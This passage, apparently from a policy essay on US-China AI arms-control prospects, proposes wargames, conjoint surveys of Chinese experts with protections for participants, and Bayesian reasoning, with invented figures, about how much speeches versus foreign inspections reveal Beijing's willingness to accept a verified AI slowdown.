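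Chinese players would know more about how ministries argue and when an official would wait for instructions. But they would also know that foreigners were watching, so some might play Beijing as more reasonable than they think it is, or follow the official line to stay out of trouble. Players in a game also don't give up real AI chips or a real lead in AI, so they can be generous without losing anything.

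Organisers could compare the two kinds of game by running the same scenario several times with Americans playing Beijing and several times with Chinese players in that role, recording each decision before the players discussed it. If the Americans refused a cap on training because they expected China to want victory, while the Chinese players refused because they expected Washington to cheat, the difference in their reasons would be useful to know even though both groups had refused.

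### Asking experts to choose between packages

Adapting the method that Lundgren and Tallberg used with the public would measure willingness to bargain more directly. Experts would see two possible deals at a time, each combining limits on AI with concessions from the United States. The following pair is a made-up example.

| Feature | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Both countries cap the size of training runs for a year | Both countries report serious AI accidents within three days |
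| Checks | Foreign inspectors visit the largest data centres | Each government reports on itself |
| American concession | No new chip controls while the deal lasts | Ten Chinese companies come off the entity list |
| Notice before leaving | Six months | One month |

The expert would say which package is better for China, and then whether each is better than no deal. The second question matters because an expert who dislikes both packages can still prefer one, and only a comparison with no deal reveals anything about a reservation point.

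Each expert would see perhaps 12 pairs of packages, with the features combined at random. Researchers could then estimate how much each feature matters. Suppose that adding foreign inspectors made experts 20 percentage points less likely to choose a package, a promise of no new chip controls made them 15 points more likely, and delisting ten companies added 5 points. The two concessions together would roughly offset the inspectors, a comparison that researchers couldn't make from speeches about openness.

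The packages could also differ in whether the United States would keep its lead, which would help separate objections to staying behind from objections to any slowdown. If experts rejected training limits in almost every package, the refusal argument would look considerably stronger.

There is no list of Chinese AI policy experts to sample from. Researchers could assemble one from members of standards committees, staff of state-linked institutes, engineers at AI companies, and scholars who publish in Chinese on AI safety, trade, chips or military affairs. They should set a target number of participants for each group, because otherwise people who already attend international meetings would probably dominate the sample. They should also report how many people in each group refused to take part.

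If 150 experts each compared 12 pairs of packages, the study would record 1,800 choices. An effect as large as the 12-point preference for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's study would be clear, but a 3-point effect could easily be due to chance. Comparisons between groups would be even less precise. The researchers should also vary which package comes first, since people in Lundgren and Tallberg's study chose the first proposal in a pair about 56 percent of the time.

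Removing names isn't enough to keep experts anonymous in such a small field. A particular institute may have only one woman over 60 who works on military AI, so researchers should collect very few personal details and publish only totals. They should also avoid paying people through accounts that can identify them. The packages offer some protection because they differ in several ways, so nobody can tell from a single choice which feature the expert cared about.

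For an especially sensitive question, researchers could ask each expert to toss a coin privately, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If 65 percent say yes, about 50 points come from the experts who tossed heads and the other 15 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30 percent of all the experts really mean yes. Researchers can't tell whether any individual "yes" is sincere. This method gives a less precise estimate, which is a serious drawback with only 150 people.

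**Legal risk.** China's counter-espionage law, which legislators broadened in 2023, covers data related to national security and interests, so an expert couldn't be sure it was legal to tell researchers what Beijing should concede to Washington. Researchers should ask only for personal opinions, never about internal discussions, and should take advice from Chinese lawyers before contacting anyone. A Chinese partner would reduce the danger, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy already runs opinion surveys, but a partner might want to remove the most useful questions. Surveying Chinese experts who live abroad would be safer, although they may have left partly because they disagree with the government. If researchers couldn't adequately protect participants in China, they shouldn't run the study there.

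Even honest answers from experts wouldn't represent Chinese policy, so researchers should ask separately what each expert would prefer and what they think Beijing would accept. If the two answers differ widely, foreigners shouldn't treat the experts' preferences as a guide to what Beijing would accept.

Researchers could test the experts by asking them to predict some near-term events, such as whether Beijing will release the Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong. Experts who did well on these would deserve more attention on the harder questions, though one chip decision is much easier to predict than a treaty.

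American experts should receive the same pairs and try to predict the Chinese answers. Their mistakes would directly measure mirror imaging. For example, if Americans expected inspectors to be the main obstacle but the Chinese experts cared more about sudden new export controls, that would be useful for Washington to know before it made an offer.

### Weighing what the methods find

Much of the disagreement about China comes from people weighing the same speech or event very differently. Its weight should depend on how much more likely it would be if Beijing were willing to accept a deal than if it were not.

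Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst starts with a 30 percent chance that Beijing would accept a verified slowdown. Xi then gives a speech in favour of keeping AI under human control. The analyst thinks a willing government would give such a speech 90 percent of the time, and an unwilling one 70 percent of the time, because it also wants to look responsible. The new estimate is:

0.30 × 0.90 / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.27 / 0.76, or about 36 percent.

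Now suppose that instead of giving a speech, Beijing admits foreign inspectors to a leading AI laboratory. The analyst thinks a willing government would do this 40 percent of the time and an unwilling one only 5 percent of the time, since it is a costly signal. The same 30 percent then becomes:

0.30 × 0.40 / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155, or about 77 percent.

A willing government is more likely to give the speech than to admit the inspectors, but admitting the inspectors is far better evidence of willingness. A willing government is about 8 times as likely as an unwilling one to admit them, but only about 1.3 times as likely to give the speech.

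| What the analyst observes | Chance if willing | Chance if unwilling | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable speech | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| No favourable speech | 10% | 30% | 13% |
| Inspectors admitted | 40% | 5% | 77% |
| Inspectors not admitted | 60% | 95% | 21% |

In the second row, the speech raises the estimate by only about 6 points, but its absence would lower it by about 17, because nearly every government willing to accept a deal would have said something. Chinese statements about loss of control are therefore worth collecting, even though they can't show that Beijing would accept a deal.

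Further speeches add little evidence, because Chinese officials don't choose their words independently. Once the leadership has adopted a line, ministers, diplomats and state newspapers repeat it whether or not Beijing would accept a deal. If ten speeches were independent of one another, each would multiply the odds by about 1.3, and the estimate would rise from 30 to about 84 percent, higher than after the inspection. Suppose instead that, after Xi's speech, each of nine other officials would repeat it 98 percent of the time if Beijing were willing and 97 percent of the time if it were not. All nine repetitions would then raise the estimate only from about 36 to 38 percent.

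The other methods can also count the same evidence more than once. Five studies that quote Andrew Yao mostly provide one piece of evidence about Yao's views, and a Track 2 report overlaps with a Western article based on an interview with a participant in the dialogue. Ten officials who criticised Washington's chip controls in nearly identical words should count as little more than one, so hawks can overcount as easily as supporters of a deal. A statement that goes beyond the official line deserves more weight, as when Liu Chong suggested that the two countries work out when training should slow or halt.

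The probabilities are judgements that people will disagree about. A sceptic might say that an unwilling government would readily show inspectors around a showcase laboratory while doing its real work elsewhere. If there is a 20 percent chance that it would do so, admitting inspectors raises the estimate to only 46 percent. The analyst and the sceptic could then argue about specifics, such as whether the inspectors chose the laboratory themselves and whether they saw its records of chip use.

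The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who initially put the chance that Beijing was willing at 5 percent, and accepted the analyst's original figures for the inspection, would end at about 30 percent. That person could reasonably still doubt Beijing's willingness after an inspection that had persuaded the analyst, but should no longer be nearly certain that China would refuse.
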